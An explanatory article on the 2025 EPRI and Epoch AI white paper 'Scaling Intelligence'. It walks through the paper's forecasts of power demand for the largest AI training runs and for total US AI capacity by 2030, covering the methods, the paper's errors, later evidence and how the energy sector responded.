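# "Scaling Intelligence": the 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI forecast of AI's power demand

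## What is "Scaling Intelligence" and what does it forecast?

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization whose members are mostly electric utilities. It forecasts how much electric power artificial intelligence will need by 2030. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, prepared the paper under contract to EPRI.

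The paper makes two main forecasts. The first is how much power the largest individual training runs will draw. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model from data, usually over weeks or months. The largest runs drew about 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the largest to draw 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The second forecast is for total AI power capacity in the United States, which is the combined peak demand of all data center capacity used for AI. Epoch AI put this at about 5 GW in 2025 and projects that it could pass 50 GW by 2030.

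The body of the paper and a companion post by Epoch AI give the full forecast range for a single run, 4 to 16 GW. The executive summary and the press release from EPRI (2025) give only the lower end, "more than 4 gigawatts", and the American Public Power Association repeated that version. There is some sense in leading with the lower figure, because Epoch AI considers growth at the top of the range less likely to be achievable, but anyone who sees only that figure will miss that the upper end is four times as high.

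### Who made it, and why

EPRI and Epoch AI released the paper on August 11, 2025. Its principal investigators were Joshua You, a data analyst, and David Owen, a senior researcher, both at Epoch AI.

EPRI is a nonprofit, founded in 1972 and based in Palo Alto, California, that researches how to generate, deliver and use electricity. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 show revenue of $509.6 million, including $244.4 million from membership fees and $261.8 million in "supplemental" revenue, mostly payments for particular projects. Federal and state contracts and grants provided $67.3 million of the supplemental revenue. Members include utilities in the United States and more than 38 other countries, along with some government agencies, regulators and other businesses. Members choose which research programs and projects to fund, according to EPRI's *Information, Communication and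 Cyber Security (ICCS) Quick Reference Guide*, so utilities have considerable influence over what EPRI studies. Utilities also have a stake in the findings, since growing demand is a reason to build and investor-owned utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build. Epoch AI published the data and code behind its forecast for a single run, so outsiders can check the numbers.

Epoch AI is also a nonprofit. It collects data on AI models, chips and data centers, and gets most of its funding from donations. Its *Funders* page lists general support grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

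Before commissioning this forecast, EPRI had published its own, *Powering Intelligence*, in May 2024. It set out four scenarios for all US data centers, not just those running AI, with electricity use growing by 3.7%, 5%, 10% or 15% a year. In these scenarios, data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 4% in 2023 to between 4.6% and 9.1% in 2030. The growth rates came from outside projections and from expert assessments that EPRI had commissioned, and the lowest was based on a financial projection made before ChatGPT's release. EPRI described the spread of AI as a "fundamental uncertainty" in its projections. It also asked for better forecasts of where and when "point loads", single customers with very large demand, would appear and how big they would be, which industry-wide growth rates cannot show.

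In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether shortages of power, chips or other inputs would stop training runs from growing. It concluded that the computation used in the largest runs could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, which would take [more than 5 GW of power]. *Scaling Intelligence* applies the same kind of analysis, based on trends in AI models and hardware, to the question utilities were asking.

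### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. EPRI equates a 1 GW data center with about 800,000 average homes, so the forecast for one training run in 2030 is equivalent to roughly 3 million to 13 million homes. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts Seattle's peak power use at about 1.7 GW and the capacity of the largest US power plant at about 7 GW. All US power plants together can generate around 1,300 GW.

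Energy, measured here in watt-hours, is power multiplied by time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours. That would supply roughly 29,000 average American households for a year, at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day each. The power needed to deliver that energy depends on how long the training run lasts. A data center drawing a steady 300 MW would use 310 gigawatt-hours in 43 days, while one drawing 150 MW would take 86 days. Assumptions about how long runs will last therefore have a large effect on the forecast.

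Both headline figures refer to peak power demand, the most electricity a data center can draw at one moment, including for cooling. Epoch AI estimates this from the capacity of the servers and buildings, not from meter readings. Average use is lower because a data center with a 100 MW peak probably won't draw that much around the clock. Utilities care about the peak because they need enough lines, transformers and power plants to meet demand in the highest hour of the year.

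Power capacity and average consumption are easy to confuse. US data centers of all kinds consumed 176 terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours) in 2023, an average of about 20 GW. "Scaling Intelligence" compares its highest projection for a single run with this average, and notes in a footnote that the projection is a capacity while the average measures consumption. The comparison with homes has the same weakness. Dividing 100 MW among 80,000 homes gives each 1.25 kilowatts, which is about a home's average draw but well below its draw on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on.

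A data center's IT power is the capacity that serves its computing hardware, excluding cooling and other building loads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data center's total power divided by its IT power, so a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 120 MW in total. PUE cannot fall below 1. Google says its data centers average 1.1, and other hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that run computing at very large scale, typically stay below 1.3 at their AI sites. Two sources can give different sizes for the same data center because one reports IT power and the other reports total power.

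Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. For recent frontier models, those among the largest by training compute when they came out, the total is around 10^26, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one such operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. The power a cluster of chips needs depends on its speed in FLOP per second rather than on the total FLOP, so the same training compute can require a large cluster for a short time or a smaller one for longer.

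Inference is running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Ostrovsky estimates that a single answer from a free chatbot takes only about 0.6 watt-hours, but people request enormous numbers of them. For the grid, the more important difference between training and inference may be location. A company can send users' requests to any data center that holds a copy of the model, but the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so developers have mostly put them in one place.

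### Why utilities care about a single run

A utility cannot tell from a national total of 50 GW how much power its own lines will have to carry. Hundreds of medium-sized data centers in different states would use as much power as a dozen giant ones, but the giant ones would be much harder to connect. A 4 GW training run at one site would need more power than most power plants can supply, as well as transmission lines to deliver it.

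The timing makes this worse. EPRI noted in 2024 that developers could build a data center and connect it to the internet in one or two years, while a new transmission line took four or more years to plan, permit and build. A utility that waits for a firm order will be late, but if it builds early and the customer goes elsewhere, it is left with expensive equipment that few people need.

A data center will usually keep drawing power after a training run ends, because AI chips cost too much to leave idle and the owner will use them for something else. A single run may not fill its data center, since companies may build extra capacity to keep their options open. They could also split a run among several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable. This approach, called distributed training, would reduce the power needed at any one site but not the total.

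The size of the largest training run also helps estimate AI's total national power demand. Several companies train frontier models at the same time, and each needs additional capacity for inference, experiments and smaller models. Epoch AI reasons that if individual runs reach several gigawatts, the whole industry will need at least tens of gigawatts.

### The record up to 2025

The forecast starts from the steady growth in the power needed to train frontier models, which rose about 2.1-fold a year over the 15 years before the white paper (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.3). That compounds to an increase of nearly 70,000-fold. The paper also uses a slightly higher rate of 2.2-fold a year, because its forecast is based only on the period since 2018 and on the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest. Both rates are estimated from hardware that developers have disclosed,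 and for some models they have not disclosed enough for an estimate.

Two models illustrate the recent part of the trend. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which had a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

The 150 MW figure for Grok 3 is easy to reconstruct. One H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. A server with eight of them also contains other processors, networking and cooling equipment, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Further overheads in a large cluster bring this to about 1,500 watts. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw 150 MW, less than half of which is the chips' own rated demand.

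From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the power used for training rose nearly sevenfold in just under two years, or about 2.7-fold a year. This is faster than the long-run trend, although a comparison of two record-setting models is weaker evidence than a trend fitted to many. Training compute rose more, about 20-fold, because chips became more efficient and training runs became longer.

Colossus's 150 MW was already a large load for Memphis. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), normally has peak demand of 3,000 MW in summer and 2,000 MW in winter, the television station WREG reported when xAI's plans became public. Colossus equaled 5% of the summer peak and 7.5% of the winter one. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, an existing substation could provide the first 50 MW after an upgrade. To get the other 100 MW, xAI needed a new substation, $1.7 million of work on a transmission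 line and approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the city. xAI also had to join a program that requires it to cut its consumption when other customers need the power. A 4 GW training run would exceed MLGW's record demand from all its customers, which was 3,533 MW in 2007.

By May 2025, xAI had doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, raising its power demand from 150 MW to about 300 MW. xAI was using gas generators to provide the power that the grid could not yet supply.

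## How does the report arrive at 4 to 16 gigawatts for one training run?

A model's training compute equals the speed of the cluster multiplied by the length of the run. The speed of the cluster equals its power multiplied by its hardware energy efficiency, which is computing output per watt. Put together, these give the power a run needs, and the same relationship holds for growth rates:

yearly power growth = compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth)

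EPRI's white paper works through an example with rounded historical figures. If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and hardware becomes 40% more efficient, then power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27, a year. This is close to the 2.2-fold growth measured from the clusters. The two figures differ because they come from different sets of models.

Epoch AI considers separately how each of the three parts of the growth might change. It expects compute and efficiency to stay roughly on trend, but training runs to lengthen more slowly than before. Its compute-based forecast therefore has power growing faster than it did in the past.

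### How fast training compute grows

In the forecast, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Sevilla and Roldán, two Epoch AI researchers, estimated this rate in 2024 from frontier models released since 2018. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the past rate, not the chance that the trend will change.

The best argument for extending the trend is that it has lasted through large changes in the field. Rapid growth began in the early 2010s with image recognition models and continued when language models overtook them around 2020. Developers also have a clear reason to keep increasing training compute, because models improve fairly predictably as it grows, a pattern known as scaling laws.

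The main argument against continued growth at this rate is cost. EPRI's white paper cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year. xAI's Memphis cluster cost around $7 billion, so at that pace a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The white paper accepts that fourfold growth must slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s", unless the economy changes drastically, so its forecast extends the trend almost to the point where it expects the trend to slow.

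The V3 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is another reason to question whether developers would need gigawatts. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, and needed only around 3 megawatts (MW) of power.

"Scaling Intelligence" argues that efficiency gains like this are not new. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year over the past decade, yet total training compute kept growing. Cheaper performance can make larger models more attractive, since the same money buys a better model. Every US hyperscaler also announced large increases in AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek released R1 that January, but the companies had other reasons to invest, so the ten-year record is better evidence. Efficiency could still slow the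 growth if more compute eventually stops producing better models, because developers would reach that point sooner with better algorithms. "Scaling Intelligence" found little sign of such a plateau.

### How much computation each watt provides

"Scaling Intelligence" assumes that efficiency grows by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two estimates. Efficiency improved by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, while Hobbhahn and colleagues found 26% a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. The larger dataset is statistically stronger, but the smaller one may better represent the chips that leading developers buy.

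It is unclear from recent chips which is right. Nvidia's B200 is about 60% more efficient than the H100, released two years earlier, a gain of about 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than a chip Google released only about a year earlier.

The higher figure also includes the gain from a change in number formats. Computers can store numbers with fewer bits, much as a person can round to fewer decimal places, and chips process these shorter numbers faster. Developers trained most models up to 2025 with 16-bit numbers. Moving to 8-bit numbers could double the computation per watt. A doubling spread over five years adds about 15% a year, so 1.33 × 2^(1/5) gives roughly 1.52. According to EPRI's white paper, developers may not achieve the full doubling. They might also use the extra speed to train larger models instead of saving power.

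Epoch AI assumed that everything around the chip would stay the same, including server overhead, cooling and the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 40%. Newer sites suggest that efficiency can improve less for a whole data center than for a chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will have 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power and computing capacity equal to 1 million H100 chips when complete. That is 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 at Colossus in 2024, so Abilene would get about 25% more computation from each watt. Two years of growth at 33% a year would have given 77%. This compares only two sites, using rounded figures, but if efficiency does grow more slowly than assumed, the same training compute will need more power than forecast.

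### How long a run can last

The forecast departs from historical trends for only one input, the length of a training run. Training runs for notable models have lengthened by 26% a year since 2010, and those for the ten largest models by about 50% a year since 2018. Epoch AI assumes this growth will slow to between 10% and 20% a year.

Many runs already take around 100 days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120. Falcon-180B took 180 days, the longest disclosed run among recent large models. At 26% growth per year, a 100-day run would become a 400-day run in six years.

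Developers have an economic reason not to train for that long. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later can use better ones and finish at the same time with a better model. In Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues calculated that a run longer than 14 to 15 months would be outdone by one that started later. If a developer cannot upgrade its hardware during the run, the best length is probably under three months. Competition also favors shorter runs, since a company has nothing new to sell while its model is still training. Under the forecast's assumptions, a run that takes 100 days in 2025 would grow to about 160 to 250 days by 2030, well short of the 14-month limit.

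In a later analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 50%. It also put the economic limit on run length lower, at about nine months, and estimated that frontier runs would reach it around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. These findings support the idea that runs will stop lengthening, but suggest the change could come later and more abruptly than the white paper assumes.

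### Turning three growth rates into a range

Epoch AI combined the three inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each growth rate from its range, puts the three values into the formula and repeats this many times. EPRI's white paper uses log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of each rate follows a bell curve, a standard choice for quantities that multiply together. The median result was power growth of 2.6-fold a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2 and 2.9.

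A hand check using the middle of each range gives 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6. The ends that most favor growth give 3.3, and the opposite ends give 2.0. The simulation produces a narrower range because three independent random draws rarely all land at the extremes.

The forecast starts from about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI derived this figure by taking its trendline for the five largest models and raising it by 0.84 standard deviations, so that it would track the largest run instead of the average of the five. The main text of the white paper gives "around 100 MW", but only the 80 MW figure reproduces the published range.

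| Yearly power growth | After five years, from 80 MW | After five years, from 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold (10th percentile) | 4.1 GW | 5.2 GW |
| 2.6-fold (median) | 9.5 GW | 11.9 GW |
| 2.9-fold (90th percentile) | 16.4 GW | 20.5 GW |

Starting the projection from Grok 3's 150 MW, the record at the time, would give 7.7 to 30.8 GW. A trendline is a safer starting point than one unusually large run, but the choice matters a good deal to anyone planning a power line.

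The estimate also depends on how fast training runs lengthen. With the middle values for compute and efficiency, a run in 2030 would draw about 9 GW if runs lengthen by 15% a year. If they kept lengthening by 26% a year, it would draw 5.7 GW, and at 50% a year, 2.4 GW.

### What if the inputs are not independent?

The simulation treats the three growth rates as independent, which EPRI's white paper identifies as a weakness of its own method. Training compute depends directly on how long a run lasts, so a developer that cannot lengthen its runs must either expand its cluster faster to keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, or expand it at the usual pace and accept slower growth in compute. The compute-based forecast assumes that the developer expands its cluster faster.

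If training runs lengthen by 40% a year, as in Epoch AI's later analysis, and stop lengthening in mid-2027, the power needed in 2030 depends on how developers respond. If they make up for it with larger clusters, the formula gives about 8 GW. If power keeps growing at its earlier pace and compute growth slows instead, the formula gives about 3.4 GW, which is below the published range.

More efficient chips might not reduce power demand, because developers could respond by training larger models, particularly if a shortage of power had been holding them back.

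The white paper calculates a historic baseline without using the three inputs, by extending the 2.2-fold yearly growth in training power since 2018. This gives 4.1 GW. Growth of 2.2-fold a year is also the 10th percentile of the simulation, so the bottom of the published range matches a continuation of the past trend. Reaching 4 GW takes a fiftyfold increase in five years, so it does not represent a slowdown.

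In an appendix, "Scaling Intelligence" checks the growth rate against a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, the large clusters developers use for training. The power capacity of the leading ones grew 1.95-fold a year. Their computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year, and dividing that by annual efficiency growth of 1.33 implies that power grew 1.88-fold. The paper describes both rates as roughly consistent with the baseline. The difference is small over one year, but over five years from 80 MW the two rates lead to 2.3 and 1.9 GW, about half the baseline's result.

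That lower result shouldn't carry too much weight, because the dataset includes machines built mainly for scientific research and the largest clusters start above the trendline. Epoch AI puts Colossus at 280 MW after its expansion in 2025. If a cluster of that size grew 1.95-fold a year from mid-2025, it would reach nearly 6 GW by the start of 2030, although a training run may not use a whole cluster.

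The pace has also picked up. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing by 1.33 again gives power growth of about 2.5-fold a year. That is close to the median forecast, but it is based on less than two years of data.

### Have training runs kept growing since 2025?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same month as the white paper, did not fit the trend. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

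The explanation lies in how developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text. They then post-train it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques then made post-training effective enough that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to cut pre-training to $20 million, with post-training still at $2 million.

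OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could spare with competitors close behind. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. From then on, the total would have to grow with it.

This case tests the efficiency argument better than DeepSeek did, because it involved a leading American developer with plenty of chips. Better methods did lead OpenAI to train a smaller model for a time. But its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so using less compute for one run did not mean using less overall.

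Public estimates show no new record after Grok 4 in July 2025. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that compiles Epoch AI's figures, lists these as the largest known runs:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 3 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | 6 × 10^25 |

These estimates are uncertain. The white paper had estimated GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10^26, half the figure here. The list also has large gaps. Its top eight include no model from Anthropic, and the only one from Google is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023. A larger run could easily be missing because its developer never disclosed enough information to estimate it.

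Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That rate comes from a line fitted through several years of models, so a few smaller recent runs would not change it much.

Companies had the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site could complete around 70 such runs in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4. A single model trained with all that compute would use nearly three times as much as Grok 4 did.

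Developers can also devote more of their computing to a single run. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. For the forecast to hold, the fastest training clusters must speed up about 3.7-fold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If both continued for five years, the largest run would need a share of new chips nearly seven times as large. That share can rise for a while, but not indefinitely. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

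OpenAI returned to larger training runs with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company said the run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This fits the prediction that the drop in run size with GPT-5 would be temporary.

It is harder to tell whether Astra put compute back on trend, because a chip count alone does not give a model's training compute. If 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips ran for 100 days at 35% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1.5 × 10^27 with 8-bit numbers. Either total would exceed Grok 4's training compute. But if compute had grown 4.2-fold a year from Grok 3, it would have reached 3 to 4 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, so Astra would need a much longer run, or many more than 100,000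 chips, to match the trend.

The chip count is a better guide to power. Epoch AI's supercomputer data imply about 2.4 kilowatts for each GB200, including overheads, and OpenAI's plan for 400,000 chips at its 1.2 GW Abilene site implies 3 kilowatts. At those rates, 100,000 chips would draw 240 to 300 MW. The forecast, starting from 80 MW, gives roughly 300 to 470 MW for September 2026. Astra's run therefore appears to be at or just below the bottom of that range, close to the historic baseline. However, the stated count is "more than 100,000", so the run's draw could be higher, and another company may have trained a larger model without saying so.

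Few other measurements are available. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the record for training power in Epoch AI's database, which was still only "over one hundred megawatts" as of August 2026. The data can lag by many months because developers disclose even less about power than about compute and rarely say when a run began. The next run may be much larger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said another 400,000 chips were on the way, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). If OpenAI used all of them to train one model, the run would draw about 1 to 1.2 GW, which is within the range forecast for 2028.

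## How does the report arrive at 50 gigawatts for the United States, and how did the energy sector respond?

The national forecast uses a simpler method than the forecast for a single training run. In EPRI's white paper, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI power capacity in 2025, projected it to 2030 in four ways, and assigned half of each result to the United States.

### The 2025 starting point

Two estimates support the starting figure of 10 GW worldwide. In the first, RAND, a policy research organization, attributed 15% of data centers' electricity use to servers capable of AI work. Data centers of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 GW, so these servers averaged 7 GW. That implies about 10 GW of capacity if they run at 70% of their maximum. RAND also estimated capacity separately, at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025.

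The second estimate comes from Epoch AI's own count of chips. By mid-2024, the stock of Nvidia and Google AI chips had the computing power of about 4 million H100s, which would need 6 GW at 1,500 watts each. Epoch AI extended this to 2025 using the growth rate of total AI computing power, which was doubling every ten months, and got 9 GW. But power demand grows more slowly than computing power. At the 64% yearly power growth that the white paper uses elsewhere, 6 GW would have reached only 7.7 GW by the start of 2025.

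The 10 GW estimate still looks reasonable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the researcher de Vries-Gao's estimate of 9.4 GW for AI systems through 2024, including servers and cooling.

The US share is less certain. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the United States used 45% of the electricity consumed by all data centers. Epoch AI expected the US share of AI capacity to be higher, because most leading developers are American and export controls limit China's access to chips. In a dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had 75% of the computing performance, although the dataset may miss many clusters, especially in China. With a 75% share, US capacity would have been 7.5 GW in 2025 instead of 5 GW, and every US projection for 2030 would be 50% higher.

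### Four routes to 2030

| Route | Yearly growth | World in 2030 | US in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in installed chips | 64% in power capacity | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Expansion of chip production | 70% in power capacity | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Hyperscaler spending at its 2025 growth rate | 40% in spending | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Hyperscaler spending as forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence | 5% in spending | 60 GW | 30 GW |

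The estimate based on installed chips is the easiest to follow. The computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold a year while efficiency improved 1.4-fold, so power use grew 1.64-fold a year (2.3 ÷ 1.4). At that rate, 10 GW becomes 119 GW after five years (10 × 1.64^5), and half of that is about 60 GW.

The chip production route uses a growth rate of 70% a year, which comes from a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues of how fast manufacturers could expand production. Their range was 30% to 100% a year, which would give the United States about 19 GW in 2030 at the low end and 160 GW at the high end. These rates cover only what factories could produce, so actual growth also depends on how many chips companies want.

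For the two spending routes, Epoch AI converted dollars into power. Bloomberg reported that hyperscalers would invest up to $371 billion in AI data centers in 2025. Half of that would buy around 5 million Nvidia B200 chips. Each needs close to 2,000 watts, for a total of 10 GW. One year's spending could therefore buy as much AI capacity as the world already had. This is why capacity grows sixfold even on the lowest route, where spending rises only 5% a year.

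The calculation based on 40% growth is difficult to reproduce. A footnote describes adding 14 GW in 2025, then 40% more each year than the year before through 2029, which would bring the world total to 163 GW. The main text describes total capacity growing by 40% a year, which would bring it to 54 GW. The published figure of 100 GW is between these two totals, and the US result could be anywhere from 27 to 82 GW depending on the reading.

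The different approaches give a wide range of results, from 30 to 70 GW, though the executive summary describes them as "broadly similar". The approaches also use the same starting figure and the same US share, so any agreement between them cannot confirm either assumption. Epoch AI cautioned that the individual projections are not robust evidence, especially for the end of the decade, because they require investment to keep growing quickly.

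### Two slips in the numbers

EPRI's white paper gives current US AI power demand as 10 GW in its discussion of how AI companies use their power, but that is the world figure. The US figure is 5 GW, so growth to 50 GW by 2030 would be a tenfold increase, not the fivefold increase that passage implies.

The other slip is in the executive summary, which puts AI's share of US generation capacity at "over 5%" by 2030. The United States has about 1,300 GW of capacity, so 50 GW is 3.8%. Passing 5% would take more than 65 GW, and only the estimate based on chip production is that high.

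The claim would be true of electricity used. US data centers consumed 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, so that total was about 4,000 terawatt-hours. AI data centers with 50 GW of capacity, running at an average of 70% of that capacity, would use around 307 terawatt-hours a year, or nearly 8% of the total. Their share of electricity is higher than their share of capacity because data centers run fairly steadily, while many power plants sit idle for much of the year.

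### Training, inference and experiments

AI companies use their computing power to train models, run inference and conduct research experiments. The split matters to utilities because inference is easier to spread over many sites. A 2024 US Department of Energy report found that companies could also move users' requests between sites according to local grid conditions, if a short delay doesn't matter. Training a large model on one site offers less of this flexibility.

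There is little evidence on how AI companies divide their computing among training, inference and research. EPRI's white paper cites a projection that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. Google reported in 2022 that inference had accounted for 60% of its machine learning energy use over the previous three years. Facebook's figures from the same year were 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments, but they may predate its work on very large language models.

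Reasoning models could shift more computing toward inference, but greater use also gives developers more reason to train better models. Erdil argued in 2024 that developers should devote roughly equal computing to training and inference, since each can make the other more productive. The white paper leaves open how computing will be divided between the two in the future.

Later evidence shows that "training" is a misleading category. OpenAI spends only about 10% of its research and development (R&D) compute budget on final training runs, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this is not unusual. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

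The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of models, and falls to about 12% without that estimate. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

For utilities, this means that much of the power used to develop models does not have to go to a single huge run. The forecasts for 2030 assume that a single run will take a larger share of capacity. Grok 3's 150 MW was about 3% of US AI capacity in 2025, while a run of 4 to 16 GW would take 8% to 32% of the forecast 50 GW.

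### How the energy sector responded

The energy trade press reported the forecast within days, mostly focusing on the national figure. Behr (2025) noted in the E&E News article *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants* that 50 GW would be more than half of US nuclear capacity. The line beneath the headline mistakenly gave 50 GW as the whole country's peak electricity needs, but the figure in the article is clearly for AI.

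Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, gave a fuller account that included the whole 4 to 16 GW range for a single run and the warnings that the national projections were not robust and that power supply might not keep up. It also repeated the "over 5%" claim. In its subheading, RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the expected growth as "sharp but not unlimited".

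Latitude Media's article focused mainly on DeepSeek. It recalled the alarm over the company's efficient model in January 2025 and reported that training would still need more power. It changed the white paper's figure from 5% of generation capacity to 5% of power generation, which happens to correct an error. But it also listed longer training runs among the reasons for the higher projections, although longer runs reduce the power needed.

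The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, connected the forecast to EPRI's work on making data centers more flexible. The association and the trade magazine Modern Power Systems both repeated a comparison from the white paper's publicity, that 50 GW would match the demand of all the world's data centers today. This compares AI's future peak capacity with data centers' current average use, which is about 47 GW.

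The energy sector cited the white paper more than scrutinized it. Direct criticism of the paper is scarce, and the sector's main dispute is about data center forecasts in general.

### Are data center forecasts inflated?

Skeptics argue that utilities count many data centers that nobody will build. A developer that wants one site may ask several utilities for power and choose whichever can connect it first, so the same project can appear in several forecasts. Some developers also apply before they have financing or a customer, because a place in the queue is cheap to hold and could become valuable. If utilities build for all of these requests, other customers may have to pay.

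EPRI accepts part of this argument. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) advises treating announced capacity as "a pipeline indicator, not a near-term peak forecast", because new data centers take years to fill up and usually peak well below their stated maximum.

A bad forecast can raise electricity prices even before a utility builds anything. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts more than any actual rise in use. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has heavy demand from data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

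US utilities raised their five-year spending plans by 20% in one year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). In *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, Gearino (2026) writes that AI companies face local resistance, limited energy supplies and questions about their business fundamentals, any of which could keep demand below the forecasts.

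The consultancy McKinsey's *Powering AI* takes the opposing view that utilities are unlikely to overbuild and that a short-term shortage of power is likely. Forecasters can discount doubtful projects. EPRI's low scenario for 2030 counts most of the data centers under construction but only 25% of those in advanced planning, and its high scenario counts only 30% of projects in early planning. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviews another remedy, which is to require developers to show they are serious by reaching a minimum stage of development or committing money before their requests can proceed.

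Duplicate requests to utilities have little effect on the 50 GW forecast, because none of its four methods counts requests. Each chip has only one buyer, even if that buyer has approached several utilities. The risk with forecasts like this is that companies will buy chips more slowly than expected.

Comparing the two kinds of forecast suggests that duplicates have not badly inflated EPRI's figures. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses expected equipment shipments to estimate that data centers will take 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI's 2026 scenarios, which start from individual projects, give 9% to 17%. If duplicates had badly inflated that range, it should be well above Berkeley's, but only its upper end is higher. A sharp fall in AI investment would make both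 forecasts too high.

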